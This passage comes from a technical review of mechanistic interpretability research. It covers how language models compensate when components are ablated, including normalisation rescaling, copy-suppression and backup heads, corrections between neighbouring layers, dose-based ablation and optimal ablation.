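Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether explanations of this kind are unique. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to run every possible circuit on its own, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time. They could also assign logic gates to the neurons in each of these circuits in an average of 536 ways.

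The median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

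These counts overstate the problem for a rule that accepts only the smallest sets, because they can include both a working circuit and the same circuit with a harmless connection added. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. They also question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account of the computation.

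*All Circuits Lead to Rome* proves that two transformer circuits with few edges in common can both preserve the model's accuracy if their contributions to the output are close enough. Under a linear approximation, this means that the contributions differ by less than half the right answer's lead. The theorem assumes that such a pair exists, so it doesn't show how common these pairs are.

Non-uniqueness can also mislead researchers who compare circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied the inputs to a circuit search in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found circuits that looked different but were interchangeable. Researchers could mistake these for separate mechanisms specialised for different inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits made of individual neurons vary much more between examples of one task than circuits made of heads and MLP layers.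 Arbitrary choices among similar neurons could explain part of this variation, but the model may really use different neurons on different examples.

One response is to look at what all the working sets share. In Yavuz's experiment on neurons that change a model's answer, any two successful subsets shared at least one neuron on most of the questions where the model was confident. In such cases, every successful subset may include the same core neurons, even if the rest vary.

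For keep-only sets, this response leads back to earlier rules. Suppose that a behaviour either survives or fails, and that removing more components never restores it. A working set is minimal if it fails when any one member is removed. A component then belongs to every minimal set exactly when removing it alone destroys the behaviour, which is the plain removal rule. It belongs to at least one minimal set exactly when removing it destroys the behaviour after some other removals, which is the group rule. In the either-or and backup networks, the minimal sets are {A} and {B}, so neither component meets the plain removal rule and both meet the group rule. Counterweights violate the assumption about removals, because removing one can restore a behaviour.

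### When one set is enough

Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it is useful. Someone who wants a smaller model that does the same task can keep either A or B. One circuit can also be enough for prediction. Gao and colleagues found that their model computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list wrongly, and the full model made this mistake. They had simplified some of their circuits by merging redundant nodes, and the prediction didn't depend on having found every copy.

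The reply is weaker when the goal is to remove a behaviour, because deleting one smallest set from the either-or network leaves the behaviour intact. The reply also depends on the inputs, since the isolated methionine circuit was sufficient only at the start of a protein.

An explanation's usefulness also doesn't show which component produced the output. Méloux and colleagues compare competing explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions in different terms. This analogy is too pessimistic for the backup network, because {A} and {B} both pass the keep-only test but only A is active in the intact network. In the either-or network, A and B are active in the same way, so choosing one as the feature would leave out the other.

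## How later layers offset a removal

When a removal leaves the output unchanged, a backup may have taken over, or a component that opposed the removed one may have stopped doing so. The rules for counting features treat these cases differently. Researchers have traced compensation to the final normalisation, to heads and neurons that oppose the removed component, to backup heads, and to the way attention spreads over the text. Backup heads and shifts of attention rely on a second source of the same information in the network, which normalisation and weakened opposition don't need.

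### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Removing a head usually makes the final residual stream smaller, so the normalisation divides it by a smaller number and whatever remains in the stream has more effect. Rushing and Nanda isolated this effect by removing a head, holding every later component at its original output, and letting only the normalising factor change. The change in that factor alone restored a significant part of the lost logit.

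Their formula describes a head with nothing after it except the normalisation. Let S be the normalising factor before the removal and S′ the factor afterwards. The change in the head's direct effect, ΔDE, is measured with the original factor. Then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

The first term is the increase in the existing logit, and the second is the loss of the head's contribution, slightly enlarged. Suppose the correct word has a logit of 10, the head supplied 0.5 of it, and the stream shrinks by about 2%, so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so 0.19 of the lost 0.5 is recovered.

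Subtracting ΔDE from both sides gives a simpler form:

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + ΔDE)

The second bracket is the part of the logit that the remaining components supply. If the removed head had supplied the whole logit, rescaling would restore nothing. So this mechanism requires other components that raise the logit of the same word, but they may do so through different computations. One head might retrieve the name of a sport while another raises the logits of all nouns. Compensation by rescaling is therefore not evidence that the network computed the removed variable twice.

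The residual stream tends to shrink after an ablation because components that promote the same word often write in similar directions. Removing one shortens the sum of their outputs, and a replacement output from an unrelated passage is unlikely to point the same way. Rushing and Nanda tested this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. The ratio of the stream's scale before ablation to its scale after, S/S′, was above 1 on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation.

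Zero ablation has the largest effect because it puts nothing back in the head's place. In Pythia-160M, zeroing a single last-layer head could shorten the stream by around 5%, and it sometimes raised the correct word's logit even though the head had been helping. The formula allows for this. With a logit of 10, a ratio of 1.05 and a lost contribution of 0.3, the logit rises by 0.5 − 0.315, or about 0.19. An experimenter who saw only the output would conclude that the head had been harmful. (The methods don't always differ this much, and for one head in GPT-2 small all three had similar effects.)

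On average, across many layers of several models, rescaling restored around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that this figure is rough. To limit extreme values, they counted negative percentages as 0% and those above 100% as 100%. They also sometimes describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a network restored 60% of a head's direct effect and rescaling alone restored 30% of it, rescaling would account for half of the self-repair.

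Experimenters can avoid the problem by freezing the normalising factor, or possibly by removing normalisation altogether. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed it from every GPT-2 model, which raised the largest model's prediction loss by only 0.03. In these versions, a head's direct effect on the logits can be calculated exactly, and any remaining compensation would have to come from other heads and neurons.

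### Suppression that weakens

The negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the score of the right name, which seems a strange thing for a trained model to do. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found an explanation by studying one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary text. It works in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already occurred. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
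2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

To test how much of the head's behaviour this covers, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything it does except attending to strongly predicted words and lowering their scores. The head kept 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's predictions.

On indirect-object sentences, the head suppresses the prediction that the name movers supply. Removing the name movers leaves the head with less to suppress, so it lowers the correct name's score by less. McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers and measured the rise in each later head's contribution to the logit difference as a share of the total rise. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the two negative name movers, together accounted for 39%. Both behave like component B in the counterweight network, and neither supplies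 the missing name.

Head 11.10 also offsets the removal of 10.7, which is one layer earlier. When 10.7 lowers a word's score, the stream predicts that word less strongly, so 11.10 suppresses it less than it would if 10.7 were removed. In this case the model does have a second component for the same job, although that job is suppression.

Neurons can oppose earlier components in a similar way. Rushing and Nanda removed a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and looked at the neuron that offset the removal most on each token. This neuron had usually been lowering the correct word's score, and lowered it less after the removal. They call such neurons erasure neurons. The layer as a whole almost always favoured the correct word, so measuring whole layers would have hidden this.

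Relatively few neurons produced much of the compensation. On more than 40% of the tokens examined in a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, a single one of the last MLP layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least a tenth of a removed head's direct effect. The neurons involved varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens. Perhaps 40% of the neurons in such a layer changed slightly, in one direction or the other, and these changes largely cancelled out, so erasure neurons account for only part of the layer's response.

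### Heads that take over

The other main response in GPT-2 small comes from the backup name movers. McDougall and colleagues found that they react to the name movers in the opposite way from the suppressing heads:

| Type of head | When the name movers predict a name | Effect of attending to that name |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing | Attends to it more | Lowers its score |
| Backup | Attends to it less | Raises its score |

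After name movers are removed, the suppressing heads attend to the name less and subtract less, while the backups attend to it more and add more. Both changes help the right answer, but only the backups copy the name from the text again. In this sense the network has a second way to compute the removed variable, although the backups use it only to a limited extent while the name movers are present.

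The two types of head also seem to respond to different signals. To test whether the backups detect that the stream already predicts the name, McDougall and colleagues changed what later heads received from the name movers. When they removed only the part that directly raises the name's score, most backups changed little, so something else in the name movers' output must control them.

In the Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues blocked the output of the retrieval heads (the counterparts of the name movers) from reaching selected later heads, while the rest of the network still received it. The suppressing heads subtracted less, as they do after a full removal, but the backups hardly changed or contributed slightly less. The backups apparently respond to some wider change that follows a full removal, not directly to the retrieval heads. This is hard to reconcile with the weights of GPT-2 small,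 where the name movers appear to reduce the backups' attention directly. The two model families may work differently, or the weights alone may be a poor guide to what the heads do on real text.

Gupta and colleagues also worked out how much of the repair in each Pythia model came from each source. The table gives these amounts in logits for the removals of about 0.8 logits described earlier.

| Parameters | Contribution removed | Suppressing heads | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalisation |
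|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The three smallest models all repair the loss completely, but in different ways, even though they trained on the same data in the same order. Suppressing heads supply most of the repair in the smallest model and almost none in the next two. In the 1-billion-parameter model, a single head accounts for nearly all of the positive response. Observing that a model repaired a loss is evidently little help in determining how it did so.

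Gupta and colleagues counted only two suppressing heads per model, so the "other heads" column covers both backups and any further heads that merely opposed the answer less after the removal. Normalisation looks less important here, at 1–15% of the removed contribution, than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments. This is partly because it rescales a difference of about 4 logits between two names, whereas the logit of a single correct word can be much larger.

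There is also a limit to how much reduced suppression can offset a removal. In GPT-2 XL, the suppressing heads took 0.41 logits off the answer in the intact model. When Gupta and colleagues removed the ten strongest retrieval heads, this suppression fell by 0.32 logits, while other heads and MLP layers added 0.51. As they removed more heads, there was little suppression left to reduce, and from twenty heads onwards the other components added at least twice as much as the reduced suppression did.

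### Attention that moves to another copy

A single attention head can also offset a removal before any later layer responds. The head computes a score for each position it can attend to, and the softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. Lowering one score therefore raises all the other weights. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values at these positions, so the other positions then contribute more to it.

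*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three positions. The weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Removing either of the first two scores moves all the weight to the other position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. As in the either-or network, the output changes only when both scores are removed, which moves the weight to the third position and lowers the output to 0.

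The same thing misleads methods that estimate importance from gradients. Write s for the weights, a for the scores, and gₖ for the rate at which the output z changes with the weight sₖ. Then

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ), summed over all k other than j

The difference gⱼ − gₖ is close to 0 when two positions have similar values, and sₖ is close to 0 when a position has almost no weight. With weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and the same values as before, the gradient for the first score is 0.49 × 0.02 × 1, or about 0.01, even though the output depends heavily on the first two positions together.

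Edin and colleagues searched for such cases among the most important 1% of attention weights in several language models. They found them in every input, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. Removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The counts depend on the thresholds they chose for calling two positions similar, so the pattern is common but its exact frequency is uncertain.

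In these cases the information is available in two positions, and the head already reads both copies in the intact network. But an earlier component may have computed it once and written it to both positions. The redundancy would then be only in storage, and removing the earlier component would eliminate both copies.

This mechanism mainly hides components that steer attention, such as the S-inhibition heads, because their influence passes through attention scores. Edin and colleagues corrected for it by flattening the softmax when computing gradients, which approximates the effect of changing several scores together, and they also froze the normalising factor. By one of their two measures, leaving out the normalisation correction did more harm than leaving out the softmax correction on all six datasets for Llama-3.2-1B, but less harm on all six for Qwen2.5-3B. The relative importance of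 the two mechanisms therefore seems to depend on the model. They add that if a real change would alter only one score, the right quantity to estimate is that score's separate effect rather than the combined effect.

### Layers that correct their neighbours

All the evidence so far comes from damaged networks. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) from the University of California, Berkeley, found a related effect in intact networks. They used cosine similarity to compare what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

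If layers only added new information or reinforced old information, the cosine similarity between the vectors they write should be zero or positive. Over about 100,000 tokens, it instead averaged about −0.2 for neighbouring layers and was as low as −0.4 for some pairs. If both vectors have the same length, −0.2 means that the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first wrote. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. The pattern appeared in five of the seven model families tested (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2) and was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers.

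Models learn this behaviour during pretraining. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, it was absent after 5% of training, visible after 21%, and grew stronger from then on. To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues varied how much of the earlier layer's output the next layer received. The opposition grew roughly in proportion to that amount. When they removed the earlier output from the next layer's input, the similarity between the two layers' outputs became positive in some layers, especially early ones, so the next layer wrote partly in the direction of what was missing.

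The correction is also selective. Patrawala and colleagues used a linear approximation to work out how the next layer would respond to a small change in each direction. For some of the main directions in the earlier layer's output, the response was close to −1 (complete cancellation), and for others it was about +0.5 (reinforcement). Removing something that the next layer would have cancelled completely has no lasting effect, even without a second computation of the variable, as in the toy network where B = −A. The positive similarity after a complete deletion more strongly suggests a second computation, because the next layer must have obtained that content elsewhere. However, it could also reflect directions that both layers write on nearly every token, whatever the input.

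Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer produces several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might produce features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the wrong ones. Corrections were indeed more frequent on numbers and punctuation, whose meaning depends on context, and later in long texts. But the researchers did not test the hypothesis directly.

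### Recovery from damaged text

Models also cope with damage to their input. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers without MLP layers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The training sequences contained no errors. When the researchers then corrupted part of a sequence, the larger model still gave the right continuation about half the time with 40% of the numbers corrupted. Removing up to all eight heads in one layer left accuracy close to its previous level, averaged over layers, so the recovery didn't depend on a specialised repair head. (An average could hide one layer that matters a great deal.)

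Garg and Beck restored the original activations at different positions to locate the recovery. In the first layer, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times as much effect as restoring an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring the intact positions had more effect, and in the late layers nearly all the effect came from the position where the model makes its prediction. The shift was similar in five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

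Much of this shift would occur in any transformer. At the start of the network, only the corrupted positions differ from the original, so there is little to restore elsewhere. At the end, the model's answer comes from the last position, so the effect must end up there. The intermediate layers are more informative because they show the damage spreading to intact positions before the model answers.

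The experiment differs from ablation because the network is intact and every activation comes from a real input. The redundancy may also be in the text. In a sequence that rises by 2, every step follows the same rule, so the remaining numbers are often enough to work it out. Recovery therefore doesn't imply that the network computes a variable in two places.

### Why models compensate

Wang and colleagues first suspected that dropout caused the compensation, but McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, which rules it out as a general cause. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models trained without dropout. The two families in which Patrawala and colleagues found no correction between neighbouring layers, GPT-2 and Phi, have designs that include dropout, which is the reverse of what the dropout explanation would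 predict. Patrawala and colleagues tentatively suggest a connection, but two families are too few to establish one. GPT-2 still compensates for removals, so models can do so without this kind of correction.

There is still no direct evidence for McGrath and colleagues' conjecture that occasional failures during training reward robustness. Garg and Beck found that practice with damage helps. After further training on sequences with half the numbers corrupted, their model was as accurate at 90% corruption as it had been at 40%. But it had already recovered from a good deal of damage before it saw any corrupted sequences. That counts against the idea that models need such practice, at least for damaged inputs, although it doesn't rule out failures inside the network during training.

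Rushing and Nanda tentatively favour another explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the stream holds a guess at the next word, and each layer adjusts it to reduce the error. Several heads may be able to do the same job, such as copying a name. The first one to activate does the job and adds a signal that it is done, which keeps the later ones inactive. If an experimenter removes the first head, the job remains undone, so a later head does it. Compensation would then occur even though no part of the network developed as a spare.

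Two of their experiments support this. When they added a head's output back into its own input, some heads contributed less, in proportion to the amount added, as expected if the output marks the task as complete. Other heads contributed more, and some showed a mixture of both. They also gave the backup name movers the stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to copy names. This suggests that both groups respond to the same sign that the task is unfinished, though the substitution also removes everything that the layers in between had written.

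The hypothesis that successive layers refine a guess fits some layers and tasks better than others. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applies a range of layers repeatedly to the same hidden state, on the reasoning that extra passes should refine the guess further, and describes its results as consistent with refinement. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped, repeated and swapped layers in transformers that make predictions from tables of data. Performance sometimes dropped immediately and recovered in later layers, but in one model it typically did not recover from changes to early layers. Early layers may prepare information that later layers need to improve the guess. Rushing and Nanda make the same point about language models, where the circuit for identifying indirect objects depends on specific signals passing from one group of heads to the next.

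Compensation could also be an artefact of the experiment, since training doesn't teach a model to handle activations that no input would produce. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair served a purpose, but became more doubtful when they discovered the effect of normalisation, which follows from arithmetic. They suggest changing individual paths instead of whole components, and avoiding zero ablation.

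This seems right for normalisation but not for the rest of the compensation. Layers correct each other even when nothing has been removed, and head 10.7 in GPT-2 small improves the model's predictions on ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues found that deleting the head's direct effect changed the model from slightly overconfident to underconfident. They leave open whether the head might have developed to limit overconfidence or to correct earlier heads that copy too readily. Either way, the head is useful in the intact model, and the compensation after a removal is a by-product. Ahmad and colleagues extend this idea to compensation in general, which they attribute to opposition already present in the intact model.

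Gupta and colleagues offer some evidence that suppression corrects earlier excess. They measured the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one after each layer. In the four smaller Pythia models, this preference rose above its final value and then fell, while in the two largest it was highest at the end. Correcting the excess might therefore take more suppression in the smaller models, so more suppression could lift after a removal. In four models that they followed through training, the excess and the suppression broadly developed together. But the excess disappeared when they compared the right name with the average of all other words instead of with the wrong name. The later layers of the smaller models may be narrowing the gap between the two names without making the right one less likely overall.

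## Whether the offsetting starts with the removal or was there before

The rival rules for counting features assume that the ablation experiment shows what it appears to show. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the experiment is misleading, because the components that seem to repair the damage were already opposing the removed component in the intact model, in proportion to its signal.

Offsetting that was there before the removal is called standing compensation. In recruited compensation, a component starts doing work that it wasn't doing before. If all compensation is standing, the problem with ablation may be that the interventions are crude, rather than that features are defined by their effects.

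### Removal as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues use matched pairs of prompts with opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false version of it. Suppose a neuron takes the value a on one prompt and a′ on its partner, and m is the midpoint between them. When running the first prompt, they set the neuron to

m + λ(a − a′)/2

and call λ the dose. It is 1 for the original value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the partner's value. Any other replacement value v also corresponds to a dose:

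λ = 2(v − m)/(a − a′)

For example, suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false version. Zero ablation gives a dose of −2 on the true statement and +2 on the false one. In both cases it pushes the verdict towards "false" rather than removing the neuron's signal.

Mean ablation gives a dose closer to 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 for a single pair. If the average value is 2 and a pair has the values 3.2 and 2.8, the doses are −5 and +5. The largest dose Ahmad and colleagues measured for mean ablation was similar in size, at 5.1. When resample ablation takes its replacement from the same set of prompts, the replacement is about equally likely to come from a prompt with the same answer or the opposite answer. The same answer gives a dose near 1, which removes nothing, while the opposite answer gives a dose near −1.

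Ahmad and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the apparent noise in self-repair, since the response varies with a dose that experimenters did not choose. They did not test this on the ordinary text that Rushing and Nanda used, where most passages have no obvious partner with the opposite answer. The problem matters less for averages than for single prompts. A fixed replacement value gives the two prompts in a pair equal and opposite doses, so if the response is linear in the dose, averaging over the pair gives the response at dose 0.

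### Measuring a component in an altered network

To find out how a later component r responds, Ahmad and colleagues nest one intervention inside another:

1. Run a prompt with the earlier neuron at dose λ, and record how strongly the model favours the right answer over the wrong one.
2. Run the partner prompt with the neuron at the same dose, and save the value of r.
3. Run the first prompt at dose λ again, but overwrite r with the saved value. The fall in the model's preference for the right answer is r's contribution, E(λ).

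A positive contribution means that r supports the right answer, and a negative one means that r opposes it. Everything after r can respond, so this is a total effect, but the experimenter measures it in a network that has already been altered. Ahmad and colleagues found that the contribution follows roughly a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ measures the strength and direction of r's response to the earlier neuron. The intercept, own, is r's contribution at dose 0, where the earlier neuron has the same value on both prompts. Any contribution at that dose must therefore come from information that reached r by another route.

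### True and false statements in four models

They tested versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 478 to 598 pairs of factual statements per model. Each model judged whether statements were true or false, and the researchers kept only the pairs where it judged both correctly. One neuron in Llama, and two in each of the other models, carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers call these neurons the core and applied the doses to them.

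Ahmad and colleagues chose the later components from the weights alone, picking neurons and other directions that raise or lower the scores of words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake". The core could influence 81 of these directions, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. They call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights and the 16 with positive slopes relays, because the latter pass the core's signal on. One counterweight in layer 38 of Gemma lowered the preference for the right verdict by about 1.1 logits in the intact model and raised it by about 0.5 when the core's signal was reversed.

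They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict the contribution at ½ and −½. The lines accounted for 65–91% of the variance there, depending on the model. This is good evidence against a switch that stays off until the core's signal falls below some threshold. It is weaker evidence that the relationship is linear, because the new doses lie between the old ones and any smooth curve would predict the contributions there fairly well. A quadratic curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error. The responses levelled off beyond full reversal.

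The size of a slope also seems partly predictable from the weights. The more closely the core's output matched the input weights of a later direction, the steeper that direction's slope tended to be (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). But this match doesn't predict the slope's sign, so it can't be used to tell a counterweight from a relay. It also correlates with the size of a direction's contribution in the intact model, so it may not reflect the slope itself.

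The opposition does not appear to come from instruction tuning, since the strongest counterweights responded the same way in the base versions of all four models. But the study covers one task, with one answer position, and a set of directions chosen for their vocabulary, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays does not show how common each is. The study would probably not have tested a component that restored an intermediate variable without writing words about truth to the output.

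### Two kinds of component with the same slope

A negative slope does not by itself show that a component opposed the core in the intact model, as the example networks illustrate. In the table, u = 1 and A has the value λ. Each entry is B's contribution, defined here as the output with B present minus the output with B set to 0.

| Dose of A | Sum | Either-or | Backup | Counterweight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
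| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.35 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.35 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.7 |

B contributes 1 − λ in the backup network and −0.7λ in the counterweight network. Both are straight lines with negative slopes, so both components would count as counterweights under Ahmad and colleagues' definition. In the either-or network, B's contribution stops rising at dose 0, so graded doses can distinguish this network from the backup network, which complete removals cannot do.

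The backup's rule for these doses, B = u − A, shows why it passes the test. B opposes A with a slope of −1, but it also receives its own copy of u, which cancels A's effect in the intact network. Both networks have the connection from A to B before the removal, and in that sense both have a standing response, but the counterweight has no separate route to the input. At dose 0, where A carries no signal, the backup contributes 1 and the counterweight contributes nothing.

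Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not rule out a component that has almost no connection to the core in the intact model but becomes active after an ablation. The toy backup differs from such a component because it responds to A proportionally at every dose up to 1. It therefore fits their law while still taking over A's function.

### What the counterweights contribute at dose 0

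Ahmad and colleagues report intercepts that can be used to check for separate routes. The table groups the 52 counterweights by the sign of their contribution at dose 0.

| Model | Counterweights | Negative | Rounds to zero | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 18 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Gemma | 14 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral | 11 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| All | 52 | 31 | 3 | 18 |

The 31 counterweights with negative intercepts still oppose the right verdict when the core carries no signal, which makes sense because about half of the verdict comes from outside the core. For example, the most strongly coupled neuron in Qwen subtracts about 2.9 logits in the intact model and 1.8 at dose 0, so it opposes the verdict less but has not taken over anything. In all four models, the counterweight with the steepest slope belongs to this group, which supports Ahmad and colleagues' account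 for the largest responses they found.

The 18 with positive intercepts support the verdict at dose 0, using information from outside the core. Most of their contributions are tiny. All eleven in Llama are below 0.01 logits, and some may be zero, since Ahmad and colleagues give no margins of error for them. Only three of the 18 exceed 0.02 logits, all in Mistral.

One of those three, a neuron in layer 24, behaves much like the toy backup. Its intercept is 0.095 and its slope is −0.093, so it contributes almost nothing in the intact model and 0.095 logits when the core's signal is gone. That is less than 2% of Mistral's average preference for the right verdict. Another, a direction in an attention head in layer 22, contributes 0.22 logits in the intact model and 0.30 without the core's signal. It fits neither description well, because in the intact model it is already active and doesn't oppose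 the verdict.

On this task, most of the strong compensation came from components whose opposition weakened after the removal. There is some evidence that other components had their own source of information, but they contributed little to the compensation.

### The backup heads in GPT-2 small

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the indirect-object task, where earlier work had reported backups. They used pairs of sentences with the two names exchanged and gave the doses to heads 9.6 and 9.9, the two name movers in layer 9. Of the known circuit's ten heads in later layers, seven had reliable straight-line responses, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope was −0.89, for the copy-suppressing head 10.7, and the next steepest was −0.13, for a backup name mover.

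One exception, the negative name mover 11.10, had a curved response. The name movers seem to affect it largely through head 10.7, which was also responding. When the researchers gave 10.7 the same doses as the name movers, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled.

They conclude that the reported backup behaviour is the release of a coupling that was already active. But they report only slopes for these heads, not intercepts, and a backup head with its own route to the name would also have a negative slope.

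*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports an experiment that helps fill this gap. The researchers scaled down the output of all three name movers in steps and, at each step, measured how much the logit difference fell when they also removed another head. The table gives the average drop for the eight backup heads and for random heads.

| Share of name movers' output removed | Removing a backup | Removing a random head |
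|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 | −0.004 |
| 25% | 0.062 | −0.009 |
| 50% | 0.076 | −0.014 |
| 75% | 0.090 | −0.019 |
| 100% | 0.104 | −0.023 |

The backups' contribution rises in almost equal steps, so Ahmad and colleagues appear to be right that the response is proportional and doesn't depend on a switch. However, the backups already support the right name in the intact model, and they contribute more than twice as much after the removal. A pure counterweight would start below zero and reach zero once the name movers were gone. The backups must therefore get the name by a route that doesn't depend on the name movers, as Wang and colleagues' original description implies.

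Freezing the backups could not have settled this, because holding B at −0.7 in the toy counterweight network makes the loss worse too.

The two studies may also have changed different parts of the name movers' output. At dose 0, a name mover still writes whatever its outputs for the two names have in common, while scaling its output to zero removes that part too. McDougall and colleagues found that most backups respond to something other than the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the name's score. If that signal is the same for both names, changing the dose would leave it in place, and the dose study would understate how much the backups respond. This might explain why backup 10.6 showed no clear response to the doses, even though its contribution tripled in the co-ablation study. The explanation is uncertain, because all ten later heads had reliable slopes in a second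 version of the dose analysis with different reference values.

### Two checks on normalisation

Both studies also had to rule out normalisation as the source of the change. *Conditional Co-Ablation* held the scaling factors of every normalisation step at their original values. The backups kept 81% of the growth in their effects, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to below zero. Freezing the factors also raised the AUC for identifying backups from 0.941 to 0.983. Rescaling evidently explains little of the backups' response, and it adds some misleading growth in heads that are not backups.

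Ahmad and colleagues checked one strong counterweight in each of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the counterweights' contributions, and at most 0.6% at full reversal. It also could not have turned opposition into support, because multiplying a contribution by a positive factor doesn't change its sign.

This looks much smaller than Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate that rescaling restores about 30% of a head's direct effect, but the interventions differ. Changing the dose replaces one signal with another, so the residual stream doesn't have to shrink. In Qwen, it grew by about 12% on true statements at the most extreme dose. Ahmad and colleagues say that experiments that delete a component still need to control for normalisation.

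### Choosing a replacement value

If ordinary ablations disturb the model by an uncontrolled amount, one might look for a replacement value that only removes information. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two kinds of damage, deletion, which is the loss of information about the input, and spoofing, which is the insertion of false information. Spoofing may make the model treat the input as a different one or give later layers a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

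Their method, optimal ablation, replaces a component with the constant that harms the model's predictions least on average. They search for this constant by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean. Every ablation that ignores the current input, including zero, mean and resample ablation, amounts to choosing a constant, possibly at random. The average damage from random constants can't be lower than the damage from the best one. Any extra damage must come from spoofing, since the best constant also carries no information about the input.

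That excess can be large. For the median head or MLP layer in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, optimal ablation caused 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. Li and Janson warn that some spoofing may remain even with optimal ablation, because any constant might convey information to later layers.

The midpoint that Ahmad and colleagues use at dose 0 is a different compromise. It varies from pair to pair, so it preserves what the two prompts have in common and should fit better with the rest of the activations. But Li and Janson object to replacements that depend on the input because they can reveal useful information. They also point out that matched prompts are hard to construct for many tasks, especially for more general behaviours.

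Neither approach reveals a redundant variable. Suppose inputs of 0 and 1 are equally common in the backup network. Mean ablation sets A to 0.5, which raises the output from 0 to 0.5 when u = 0. A therefore seems to matter, but all of this damage is spoofing. Optimal ablation sets A to the best constant, 0, which causes no damage on either input, so A looks unused. The same happens in the either-or network. Optimal ablation measures what the model loses more cleanly, but the measure is zero when a backup covers the whole loss.

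Other components can affect the result whichever replacement value the experimenter chooses. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2026) show that patching effects include interactions between components. According to Ahmad and colleagues' summary of the work, these interactions on the indirect-object task grow in proportion to the distance between the original and replacement values, and their sign depends on the head's role. A replacement closer to the original would then reduce the interactions without eliminating them.

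### When compensation can hide a feature

The two kinds of compensation have different consequences for a definition based on removal. Suppose A contributes λ to the output and a later component B contributes own + γλ. The output is then

own + (1 + γ)λ

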